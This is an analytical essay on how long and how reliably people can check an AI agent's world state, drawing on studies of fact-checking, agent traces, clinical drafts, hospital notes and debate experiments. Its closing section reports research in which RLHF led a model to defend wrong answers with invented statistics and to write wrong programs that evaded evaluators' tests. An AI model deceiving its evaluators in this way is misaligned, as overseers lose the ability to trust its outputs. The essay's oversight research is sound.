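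Treating c as fixed can underestimate checking time. A text search finds a mention of the onion about as quickly in a long log as in a short one, but confirming that a statement is unsupported can mean reading the whole log, as with the kitchen exit. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, then examined 30 facts the checkers had marked as unsupported. In ten cases, a few words in a single sentence contradicted the fact. In seven, someone had to read the whole page to find the error, as with a film credit that appeared on neither the actress's page nor the film's. Another three were the checkers' mistakes, typically because the fact wasn't on the person's own page. One of those facts was on a different page.

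The term for pairs can sometimes be dropped. Two contradictory statements can't both match the source, so someone who compared every statement with the source without making mistakes wouldn't need to compare the statements with each other. Comparing pairs is useful when there is no source, or to catch errors the first check missed. But it can miss contradictions that involve more than two statements. For example, any two of "There are three onions", "Two onions are on the counter" and "Two onions are in the fridge" can be true together, but all three can't.

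### Four hundred statements

The table is for an example state of 400 statements of 12 words each, or 4,800 words, and a log of 1,000 entries. The times per statement, entry and pair are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Job | Assumed pace | Time | If the state doubles | If the log doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the state | 238 words a minute | 20 min | 40 min | 20 min |
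| Check each statement | 1 minute each | 6 h 40 min | 13 h 20 min | 6 h 40 min or more |
| Search the log for omissions | 15 seconds an entry | 4 h 10 min | 4 h 10 min or more | 8 h 20 min |
| Compare all 79,800 pairs | 5 seconds a pair | 111 h | 444 h | 111 h |

Only the reading speed comes from measurement. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would take 16 to 27 minutes to read this state.

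People probably slow down when they're looking for mistakes. In older tests that Brysbaert describes, students marked a word that spoiled the sense of a short paragraph. They read college-level text at 212 words a minute on one test. On another, the speed was 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130 words a minute, reading the 400 statements would take 37 minutes. That's still a small part of the total, so uncertainty about reading speed hardly affects it.

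The time per statement matters much more. The source check takes 3 hours 20 minutes at 30 seconds per statement, and 13 hours 20 minutes at two minutes. Reading through the state in 20 minutes is a different and much smaller task.

The checker doesn't need to compare all 79,800 pairs, because a statement about the cookbook and one about the west exit can't conflict. If the state describes 40 objects with ten statements each, and the checker compares only statements about the same object, there are 1,800 pairs, which take two and a half hours. The time then grows in proportion to the number of objects. This method depends on sorting the statements correctly. If someone files "The cheese is in the fridge" under cheese, the checker won't compare it with "The fridge is empty" and will miss the contradiction.

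Checking may still leave errors. If 2% of the 400 statements are false and the checker catches 30% of those, on average 5.6 of the 8 errors remain. The 30% is in the range that Biro and colleagues found for physicians given faulty drafts, and the 2% is a guess. The next table varies both percentages.

| Share of statements false | Errors present | Left if 30% caught | Left if 50% caught | Left if 90% caught |
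|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 8 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 20 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Even the last column is less reassuring than it looks, because a checker with a 90% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, would catch all eight only 43% of the time.

### How long paid checkers took

Researchers often skip human checking of long texts. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on systems that write long summaries and found that 73% had no human evaluation of them. Twenty of the papers described such evaluation as difficult, slow or expensive. But a few groups have done it and recorded the time or the cost.

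Min and colleagues paid fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost $4. If all of that paid for checking, each biography took 10 to 16 minutes. The biographies had about 34 separate facts on average, so each fact took roughly 17 to 28 seconds. The conditions were favourable because biographies are mostly concrete, the source was Wikipedia, and each worker saved time by checking three biographies of the same person together.

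Krishna and colleagues timed people checking summaries of science-fiction stories for planted errors. They changed a name or added a negation in 50 clauses and mixed these with 50 correct ones. Freelancers with professional writing or teaching experience compared the clauses with the stories, which averaged about 5,200 words. The freelancers judged 93% of the clauses correctly and took a median of 41 seconds for each. The first five clauses of a summary took a median of 116 seconds each, and people sped up as they got to know the story. The mean time per clause was probably higher than the median, because a single long reading at the start would barely affect the median.

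Hiring cheaper workers may not save money. On a similar screening task, crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 62% of the clauses correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Checking against book-length sources costs far more. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read a recent novel to check five AI-written summaries of it, claim by claim. Each book took about 11 hours and cost $200. There were 3,158 claims across 26 books, so each claim took about 5.4 minutes and cost about $1.65 on average. The novels averaged 121,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), or around 90,000 words, so a checker who hadn't read the book would have needed nearly six more hours to read it.

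| Work | What people checked | Time per item | Time for 400 items | Agreement between checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Facts in short biographies | 17 to 28 seconds | 2 to 3 hours | 88% to 96% |
| Krishna and colleagues | Clauses, some with planted errors | 41 seconds | 4.6 hours | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |
| Kim and colleagues | Claims about a novel | 5.4 minutes | 36 hours | 91%, Cohen's kappa 0.62 |

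The assumed minute per statement falls inside this range, but the longest time is more than ten times the shortest. This is partly because claims about novels are harder to check. Half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed needed indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one claim was that a character stirred up tensions, and the reader had to judge whether an encounter in the book amounted to that. The checkers also had to quote evidence and explain their decisions, which added time. One checker said they could tell right away whether a claim was true but struggled to find a quotation that proved it.

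Checking a line like "The red onion is raw" is closer to checking a fact in a biography, if the onion appears by name in the log. Checking a line that someone has to infer from several events, such as one about the deleted file that appears in no output, is closer to checking a claim about a novel. A 400-line state with mostly plain facts might therefore take an afternoon to check, and one about relations between two countries might take a working week.

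Spending longer on checking wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Min and colleagues examined facts that two checkers had labeled differently, and found that mistakes caused 21% of the disagreements. In about 70%, it was debatable whether Wikipedia supported the fact. For example, Chadwick Boseman had produced one music video, and it was debatable whether he "was a producer".

### Agent traces

A trace is a record of everything an AI agent did on a task, including its tool calls and what they returned. Checking a trace is similar to checking a world state because both involve following a long sequence of events. But people who check traces look for bad decisions as well as false statements, so their times are only a rough guide to how long it takes to check a world state.

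For *TRAIL* (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), annotators went through traces step by step, marking each error with its type, evidence and severity. This first pass took 30 minutes per trace for information-finding tasks and 40 for software-fixing tasks. Four rounds of verification added 20 minutes each, for a total of about 110 or 120 minutes. The collection had 148 traces with 1,987 steps in total, according to *AgentCompass* (2025), which used it to test an automatic checker. The first pass therefore took roughly two to three minutes a step, and over eight with verification included.

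The verifiers changed between 5.3% and 5.6% of the steps in the traces they reviewed, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. This is less impressive given that only 575 steps in the whole collection (29%) contained an error, so there was about one change for every five faulty steps. A reviewer who starts from someone else's labels may also accept them too readily, as people do with AI drafts.

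The answer key was useful, but it still contained mistakes after two hours of checking per trace. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that annotators assigned related errors inconsistently, sometimes to the tool's step and sometimes to the model's. In other cases, the written reason for a label contradicted the text it referred to.

People don't always agree on which step went wrong, even when they have the correct solution and can run the software. In *CodeTracer* (2026), the researchers labelled coding agents' traces themselves with both of these aids. Two people independently labelled 15% of the traces, and their agreement on the step critical to the error had a kappa of 0.73.

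One way to cut the time is to have LLMs do the labelling. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model labels a trace first, answering the same questions as the human annotator. Two models agreed on 91% of labels, a kappa of 0.82. That's higher than the agreement between people in *CodeTracer*, but the two papers used different labels and traces, and two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

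### Records and drafts in the clinic

Doctors read under more realistic time pressure than paid annotators. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, asked primary care doctors to time themselves reading simulated patient records before summarising them. Each record covered ten consultations. The median reading time was 7 minutes 8 seconds, most of a standard ten-minute appointment in Britain. Times ranged from 1 minute 25 seconds to 20 minutes. GPT-4 took a median of 16 seconds to summarise the same records. The doctors read only to understand the record, so checking it against another source would have taken more time.

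*For the record*, a review of AI scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-written draft note. It notes that researchers seldom measure this burden. In another study in the review, the software produced a first draft of the note for a 15-minute consultation in about a minute.

Checking an AI draft can use up the time the draft saves in writing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who could start each reply from an AI draft or a blank page. When they kept a substantial part of the draft, they spent less time writing (a median of 74 seconds against 88) but more time reading before they began (53 against 34). In total, a reply took 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, a difference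 that could easily be due to chance. The replies based on drafts were longer, with a median of 54 words against 34, so clinicians sent more text in about the same time. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the replies with and without drafts may have answered different kinds of message.

Heavily editing a draft may take doctors longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers measured how much text would need editing but have not yet measured how long the editing takes. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages. He guesses that the benefit would be substantial only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of a draft.

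Editing time is a poor measure of how well anyone checked. When physicians in Biro and colleagues' study sent a faulty draft unedited, their editing time would have been close to zero. A system's designers could therefore mistake a fall in recorded checking time for an improvement in the drafts.

### Length or haste?

A person with an hour to check a state has 90 seconds per line if the state has 40 lines and nine seconds per line if it has 400. If that person misses a larger share of errors in the longer state, the cause could be the length itself or too little time per line. Allowing more time helps with the second cause but may not help with the first.

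People clearly miss more errors when they hurry. In van Jaarsveld and colleagues' experiment, people missed far more faulty questions when told to be fast as well as accurate. Length seems to matter too, because Glenberg and colleagues' students missed more contradictions in texts with two extra paragraphs, even though they had no time limit. But the students may have read the longer texts faster, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of haste.

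Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues divided the drafts that clinicians used into three groups by length, and their figures suggest that people don't slow down enough when there is more to read.

| Median length of draft | Time before starting to edit | Time editing | Total time | Total per word of draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 words | 56 s | 43 s | 117 s | 3.4 s |
| 53 words | 53 s | 74 s | 144 s | 2.7 s |
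| 100 words | 55 s | 145 s | 198 s | 2.0 s |

The times are medians, so the two parts don't add up to the total. Before they started to edit, clinicians spent no longer reading a 100-word draft than a 34-word one. They may have done some of the reading while editing, and some of the total time went on the patient's message, which they had to read anyway. So the fall in time per word is consistent with clinicians being less careful with long drafts, but doesn't prove it.

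Since Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s, software teams have often limited how many lines reviewers cover in an hour, believing that faster reviewers find fewer defects. Records of ordinary reviews can't fully establish this, because slower reviewers may also be more careful, and finding many defects slows a review down. It would also be unwise to apply these limits to world states, because code reviewers look more for faulty logic than for disagreement with a log.

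An experiment could separate the effect of length from the effect of time pressure by giving one group 40 lines to check, a second group 400 lines with the same time per line, and a third group 400 lines with a tenth of the second group's time. If the first two groups catch the same share of errors, length alone does no harm, and a designer could handle long states by paying for more hours of checking.

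A source check of 400 statements fills a working day, and people might check less well as they tire. The direct evidence on tiredness is thin but fairly reassuring. In a 1955 test by Tinker, which Brysbaert describes, students marked the wrong word in one easy paragraph after another for half an hour. They kept up 317 words a minute, about the same speed as students who did it for less than two minutes. Kim and colleagues looked at whether people's judgments changed between the first summary of a novel and the fifth. They found 46 pairs of claims with the same meaning, one from each summary, and people had given both claims in every pair the same label.

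We can learn little from either result about long checks of a mostly correct state. Tinker's students found an error every 30 words, which probably kept them alert, whereas the monitoring research described earlier found that detection falls over time when signals are rare. Kim and colleagues' checkers may have remembered their first answers, and a checker can also be consistent by missing the same error twice.

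### How much a sample can establish

When a full check takes a day, a natural alternative is to check a random sample. Krishna and colleagues tested this by discarding some of their annotations and rescoring the summaries from the rest. With half the clauses, they ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as with all of them (Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.78 to 0.89), but the scores from different annotators varied 30% to 40% more. They warn that sampling may work less well on summaries with very few errors, and a good world state would also have very few errors.

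For rare errors, it helps to ask how many correct statements in a row would rule out a given number of errors. Suppose that the state of 400 statements contains D false ones and that someone checks a random sample of m without making any mistakes. The chance that the sample contains no errors is

(400 − m)/400 × (399 − m)/399 × … (D factors in all)

If that chance is below 5%, finding no errors in the sample rules out D or more errors with 95% confidence. The table gives the smallest sample that meets this threshold and the time needed to check it at one minute per statement.

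| To rule out | Statements to check, all correct | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors (2%) | 124 | 2 h 4 min |
| 4 or more errors (1%) | 211 | 3 h 31 min |
| 2 or more errors (0.5%) | 311 | 5 h 11 min |
| Any error at all | 380 | 6 h 20 min |

Sampling saves a lot of time when someone just needs to know that a state is roughly right, but only 20 minutes when they need it to be entirely right.

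The table also assumes that the checker catches every false statement. If a checker had only a 30% chance of catching each one, checking all 400 statements and finding no errors would not rule out eight errors, because the chance of missing all eight is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%. Anyone who reports finding no errors should therefore also report the checker's detection rate on planted errors.

The sample has to be random, not just the first page. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were more often unsupported than earlier ones, so a sample from the top would make the text look more accurate than it is. Sampling the state's statements can't reveal omissions, so to estimate those, the checker has to sample the log and check whether each entry that belongs in the state is there. With a log of 1,000 entries, about 260 sampled entries would all have to pass to rule out omissions of 1%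 or more.

An error rate also counts every error equally. Suppose the only false statement among the 400 is "The stove is off", which the agent consults before it leaves the house. The error rate is only 0.25%, but a random sample of 124 statements has a 69% chance of missing the false statement. It would be more sensible to check every statement that the next action depends on and sample the rest, though the checker would first have to know which statements the action depends on.

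## Studies of records that are updated again and again

Suppose the player in the kitchen moves the cheese from the fridge to the counter, and the agent updates its state. Someone checking the new version has to confirm the line that says the cheese is on the counter, and notice if another line still says it is in the fridge. The new version also says that the only exit leads east, a mistake the agent carried over from the previous version, and a checker would have no reason to look at the exit when only the cheese had moved.

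How hard these records are to check depends partly on whether the system rewrites the whole state at each update or writes down only what changed.

### Rewriting the whole state

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that replaces its history with a written belief state. At each step, an LLM receives the task rules, its previous belief state, its last action and the result, and rewrites the whole belief state. It then chooses an action using only the rules and the new belief state. The agent therefore loses any fact omitted from the new belief state unless the environment reveals it again.

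The paper first appeared in December 2025. A later version compares this agent with one that keeps the full history, on 40 tasks in each of five environments. In Wordle and Mastermind, the agent works out a secret word or four-digit code from feedback on its guesses. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, it narrows down the answer by asking questions, and in Customer Service it diagnoses a fault from a customer's replies.

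Replacing the history with the belief state lowered success by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some environments, a model did about as well without the history. All three models are well over a year old, and newer ones may lose less.

Lidayan and colleagues read the belief states and concluded that omissions and wrong updates often explained the loss, but they don't report how much each caused. They also tested agents that wrote belief states and kept the history. Where the loss was large, these agents generally did better than those with only the belief state, so the loss seems to come more from not having the history than from the extra writing.

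One of their examples, a game of Mastermind with the secret code 4518, shows how an error enters the state. R1's state correctly allowed 12 codes, including 4518. R1 then guessed 4517, and the feedback was that three digits were in the right place and none were misplaced. Three of the 12 codes fit this feedback: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1 generated false feedback for a guess it had never made, inferred from it that the 7 was correct, and dropped the correct code, keeping only 4527 and 4537.

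A checker with the old state, the guess and the feedback could find this mistake in a few minutes by testing the 12 codes. It would be harder to find one step later. If R1 then guessed 4527, the feedback would fit neither remaining code, so the checker would know that something had gone wrong but not when. Lidayan and colleagues found that models correct themselves after contradictory feedback, though sometimes too late to win. In the kitchen, nothing contradicts the line about the exit until the player tries to leave.

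A state can also be wrong because the observations were wrong. In a game of Twenty Questions where the answer was "waistcoat", R1's state after 15 questions described a strapless bridal top, and Gemini's described a shirt with short sleeves. Another LLM had answered the questions, so either state may accurately record wrong answers. Gemini listed its facts one by one, which would let a checker match each to an answer in the log, whereas R1 merged its facts into a summary. Gemini's style takes more space. By step 20, its states averaged 52% of the length of the history, compared with 27% for R1, and in Twenty Questions Gemini's states grew longer than the history.

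Training can reduce the loss. Lidayan and colleagues trained a small model on a combination-lock game in which a program can work out exactly which characters remain possible, and they rewarded the model when its states matched the program's. This model made 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 for a model trained without the reward and 9.7 for one with the full history. The researchers stopped grading each game at the first wrong state, since later states might only be repeating an earlier error. People who count errors in a series of records need a similar rule, because one mistake carried through 20 versions could count as one error or as 20.

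### Twenty edits to the same document

The belief states in these games were mostly short. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 LLMs edit longer documents, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music, from 52 fields. The edits came in pairs, and the second was meant to undo the first. For example, a model might split a ledger by type of expense and then merge the parts back into date order. A perfect model would restore the original document, so a program could score the result by comparing it with the original.

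The table shows the scores of the three strongest models, where 100 means that nothing was lost or altered.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Scores after the first few edits did not show how far the models would later decline and diverge. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1), but after 20 edits they scored 48.3 and 64.1.

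These scores can't be converted into a share of false statements. The edits were also more demanding than most updates to a world state, which should leave nearly every line unchanged. A world state would probably lose less per update, but it might go through hundreds of updates in a day.

Laban and colleagues found that four models did worse when given tools for reading and writing files and running code, by an average of about 6 points after 20 edits. The setup was basic, and the models still mostly wrote out files instead of using code to make small changes. Rewriting the whole document seems an obvious cause of errors, because each rewrite gives the model a chance to damage lines it had no reason to touch, but this experiment provides little evidence about a system that can only record changes.

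### Recording only the changes

Such a system writes a delta, a description of only what changed between two states. Li and colleagues explain that the better choice depends on the size of the state. A web page can run to thousands of tokens, of which a click may change only a handful of elements, so writing out the next page in full is wasteful. In text games with short states, full rewriting works well, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which models got about 99% of single steps right. (Even at that rate, if errors were independent, a run of 50 steps would be free of them only about 60% of the time.)

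*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a web agent that uses deltas. Before it clicks, the agent has an LLM describe what each possible click would change. For a link marked "Electronics", the LLM might predict that three sub-categories will appear. Gu and colleagues preferred describing changes to predicting the page's code, partly because code requires exact details, which an LLM is prone to invent. They did not claim that deltas are better overall.

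Later comparisons supported that caution. Li and colleagues reported that descriptions of changes were about as useful as full pages for choosing between actions when the agent planned a short way ahead, but got worse faster than the other formats as it planned further ahead.

In the tests that Gu and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, looking further ahead meant imagining only two or three steps. They attributed the decline mainly to the LLM proposing next actions that weren't available on the page it had just predicted. Deltas may encourage this mistake because they describe what changed and don't list the buttons that are still there. However, the agent imagined these steps without seeing any new pages. An agent that keeps a record of real events gets a new observation after each action, so its deltas might be more reliable.

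A designer can also have each delta checked before it is applied to the state. In Trace2Env (Long and colleagues), an LLM agent proposes a list of changes, each to a single entry. A program tries them on a copy of the state and commits them only if they satisfy the environment's rules and constraints. This should stop many impossible changes, but it is less suited to catching a change the agent forgot to propose, because the program mainly examines the proposed changes.

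### Yesterday's text in today's hospital note

Hospital records are the closest human equivalent to a world state that is repeatedly updated. A doctor usually has to write a new progress note for each patient every day, and often starts by copying the previous one. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted text as duplicated if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's notes. Half of the words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. The share was highest in notes that staff have to update often.

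Some copying is correct. An allergy should appear in the record every day, just as most lines of a world state should survive an update. But the repetition makes new information hard to find. A doctor with ten patients whose records were of median length would have about 43,000 words to read, which takes three hours at an ordinary reading speed. Steinkamp and colleagues also argue that a copied error can spread until there are too many copies to correct. They would prefer staff to edit one shared document with a version history, which is close to how a world state works.

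*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examines how often copied text is wrong in notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. Copied text made up 42% of the notes by residents (doctors in training) in 2017 and 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied parts of 173 notes with sources such as medication records, scans and signed orders, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes.

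Omissions made up 61% of the errors, commission errors 28% and stale statements 11%. Failures to update probably caused more than 11% of the errors. For example, one note contained the line "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans in the past day. Grattan and colleagues classed this as a commission error. Some omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan, may also have occurred because nobody updated the copied text when the order changed.

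Stale statements were more common in notes with more copied text and in notes written later in a patient's stay, but both correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.15). The total number of errors didn't rise with the length of the note or the stay, so the study doesn't show that records accumulate errors over time.

It also doesn't show how long an error lasts. The line about imaging had survived for two days, but Grattan and colleagues didn't follow individual errors from note to note. Even finding where an error began can be difficult, because the hospital's software may credit text to someone who copied it instead of the person who first wrote it.

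The evidence of harm is mostly indirect. Grattan and colleagues didn't assess whether the errors hurt anyone. They cite studies that linked heavy duplication to readmissions and hospital-acquired infections, but sicker patients may have longer, more repetitive records and also do worse for other reasons. They also cite work that found fewer readmissions when hospitals restricted copying, and malpractice settlements in which documentation errors played a part. None of this evidence shows how often a copied error causes harm.

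### Errors that nobody found

An audit counts only the errors that a reviewer finds. In the Oregon study, the reviewer couldn't check what patients had said about their symptoms, because no other document recorded it. Grattan and colleagues think they undercounted for this reason. They may also have counted some correct statements as errors when an order changed shortly after the doctor finished the note. Another audit, cited in *From Sentiment to Signal*, found errors in 58% of notes with copied content. The gap between 58% and 86% could be due to better notes or a less thorough search in the second audit.

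If two reviewers work separately, their results can be used to estimate roughly how many errors both missed. Suppose that one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first's 30, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the errors, there are 50 in total. The two lists contain 38 different errors, so both reviewers missed 12. The number missed is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for the other. The Oregon study had only one reviewer, so even this rough estimate isn't possible for it.

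The problem is worse for the ordinary error log of an AI system, which contains only the mistakes someone happened to notice and report. A log could be short because the states are accurate or because nobody is checking them.

### Facts lost between shifts

*The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes* compared what staff should have passed on at shift changes during surgery with what they did pass on. On average, staff left out 17% to 18% of the required information, and in the worst cases well over half. With a checklist, the average fell to between 12% and 14%.

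People can also forget information after they receive it. In *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*, physicians recalled an average of 7.6 key facts 15 minutes after receiving a patient. The average rose to 8.9 by the end of a trial of a structured handover format. Physicians tended to remember more when the rescue crew had told them more.

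If each handover lost 18% of the facts at random and nobody recovered any, 55% would remain after three handovers. Hospitals do better because staff can check the chart or ask the patient. An ABBEL agent in effect hands over to itself at every step, with no separate record to consult.

### When updates outrun the checker

A person can check only so many updates in an hour. Suppose that U updates arrive each hour, that each changes k statements, and that checking one statement takes c seconds. The checker falls behind when

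U × k × c > 3,600

The table uses 41 seconds per statement, the median time freelancers took to check a clause against a story in Krishna and colleagues' study. The update rates are made up.

| Updates per hour | Statements changed in each | Checking needed per hour | Unchecked updates after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 41 min | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 41 min | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 h 3 min | 246 |
| 360 | 1 | 4 h 6 min | about 2,180 |

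The limit is about 88 updates an hour if each update changes one statement, and 29 if each changes three. People in hospitals already work near such rates. Critical-care physicians in *Handover patterns* spent an average of 2 minutes 58 seconds handing over each patient, or about 20 patients an hour, and their sessions lasted only half an hour. An agent that acts every ten seconds would produce 360 updates an hour, 18 times the physicians' rate.

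Hiring more checkers would solve only part of the problem. If 2% of the updates in the third row introduce an error that stays until someone catches it, 9.6 errors would accumulate in eight hours without checking. If a checker catches half of the errors in the updates they examine, one person checking without a break would cut that to 7.3, and enough people to check every update would cut it to 4.8. Meanwhile, the agent would act on the remaining errors and write new states that depend on them.

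### Checking only what changed

The table assumes that the checker looks only at the changed statements. Checking all 400 statements in the earlier example against the log took 6 hours 40 minutes, so a full check after every update would limit the system to about one update per working day. Checking three changed statements takes about two minutes. If a state changes often, it is hard to avoid some version of this shortcut.

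Comparing successive versions works well for catching accidental damage. If an agent rewrites the kitchen state to move some cheese and drops the line about the cookbook, a program that compares the two versions will show the deletion, and the checker can ask why it happened. This comparison would reveal many of the losses that Laban and colleagues measured. It is less useful if the model also rewords lines it should have left alone, because a checker then has to read dozens of harmless changes to find the deletion.

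A delta helps much less when a statement should have changed but didn't. When the player moves the cheese, the agent might add "The cheese is on the counter" and leave "The cheese is in the fridge" in place. The addition is correct, so the delta passes. To find the stale line, the checker has to work out everything the action should have affected and search the rest of the state for those facts. Some changes have no action to start from. An onion left on a hot stove will burn while the player is in another room, and if the agent writes no update, there is no delta to check.

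A checker who reads only the deltas also assumes that the previous state is correct. If the 400-line state starts with eight false statements, a checker could check every delta perfectly for a month and still miss any of the eight that no later event affects. A false statement can also make a bad update look right. Once R1 had ruled out 4518, a checker who compared its next state only with the previous one would have had no reason to put that code back. Finding such errors requires occasionally comparing the full state with the log.

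## Experiments with checkers who do not know the subject

So far, the person checking the kitchen state has had the log and been familiar with kitchens. Many checkers will lack either the log or knowledge of the subject, and more time won't always help them. The table gives three reasons a reader may be unable to check a line, with an example line for each.

| What the reader lacks | Line in the state | Why the reader is stuck |
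|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | The only exit leads east. | The reader understands the line but can't open the log, which gives the exit as west. |
| Facts about the subject | The patient's potassium is 6.8 mmol/L, which is normal. | The log confirms the 6.8, but the reader doesn't know that normal levels are roughly 3.5 to 5. |
| The concept | The dough is in condition 7. | The agent has found a pattern that predicts which loaves will collapse, and bakers have no word for it. |

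A reader could settle the question of the exit by opening the log, but couldn't check the potassium figure that way, because the log has the same number. The log also wouldn't explain what "condition 7" means.

### Judges who can't see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave judges less information than their advisers. Each judge saw a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story itself. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Advisers who had the story argued for an answer and could show the judge short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. In "consultancy", the judge had one adviser, who had an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. In "debate", two advisers argued for opposite answers. Most of the 19 people who took turns as judge and adviser came from New York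 University's debating team.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment that used LLMs as the advisers and also tested judges who had no adviser. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

| Study | Advisers | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
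| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | LLMs | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People who can read the whole story answer about 90% of such questions correctly, so two advisers nearly made up for the missing text.

Someone who reads a world state without its log is like a judge with one adviser, except that the state usually isn't meant to mislead anyone. Judges did worse than the 74% suggests when the adviser was wrong. Dishonest human advisers deceived them 40% of the time, so the judges caught the deception about 60% of the time. They also had far more reason to be suspicious than someone who opens a usually reliable state every morning.

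In 52% of the mistakes judges made with one human adviser, the judge never got the key passage from the adviser. The quotes they did get were genuine, but judges typically saw about 6% of the story, and the adviser chose which parts. A world state that cites its own log entries gives a reader the same sort of evidence.

Michael and colleagues also used a score that penalized judges for taking longer. It was the base-2 logarithm of the probability a judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round the judge asked for. A judge who immediately answered "50–50" would score −1. Judges with one human adviser averaged −1.24, so by this measure they would have done better not to consult anybody. Judges with two human advisers averaged −0.89.

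The results with GPT-4 as the adviser are out of date. In 2023 it argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues made their LLM advisers more persuasive, partly by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing. The judge's accuracy then fell with one adviser and rose with two. The judge in that test was an LLM, so the test doesn't show how much people's accuracy would fall, but it is a reason not to rely on the 80% in the table.

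### Three minutes with the story

Access to the story helps only if people have time to use it. The hard questions in these two studies came from a collection called QuALITY. They were chosen because most people got them wrong after 45 seconds with the story, while people without a time limit got them right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, let people read the passage but gave them only three minutes. Passages averaged 5,000 tokens, or about 16 minutes of reading at an ordinary speed, so evaluators had time for about a fifth of the text. The researchers studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers like those they rated highly. If raters can't tell which answers are right, the method may reward any answer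 that sounds right.

Thirty-five evaluators judged answers to questions about the passages, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged short programs. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
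|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage | Predicted approval of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests, as a stand-in for human approval | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, and the model's answers had hardly become more accurate. The rate fell because the model's errors had changed, not because the evaluators made less effort. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which people noticed. Afterwards it kept to one answer and supported it with invented statistics. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, and some passed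 every test the evaluator thought to write.

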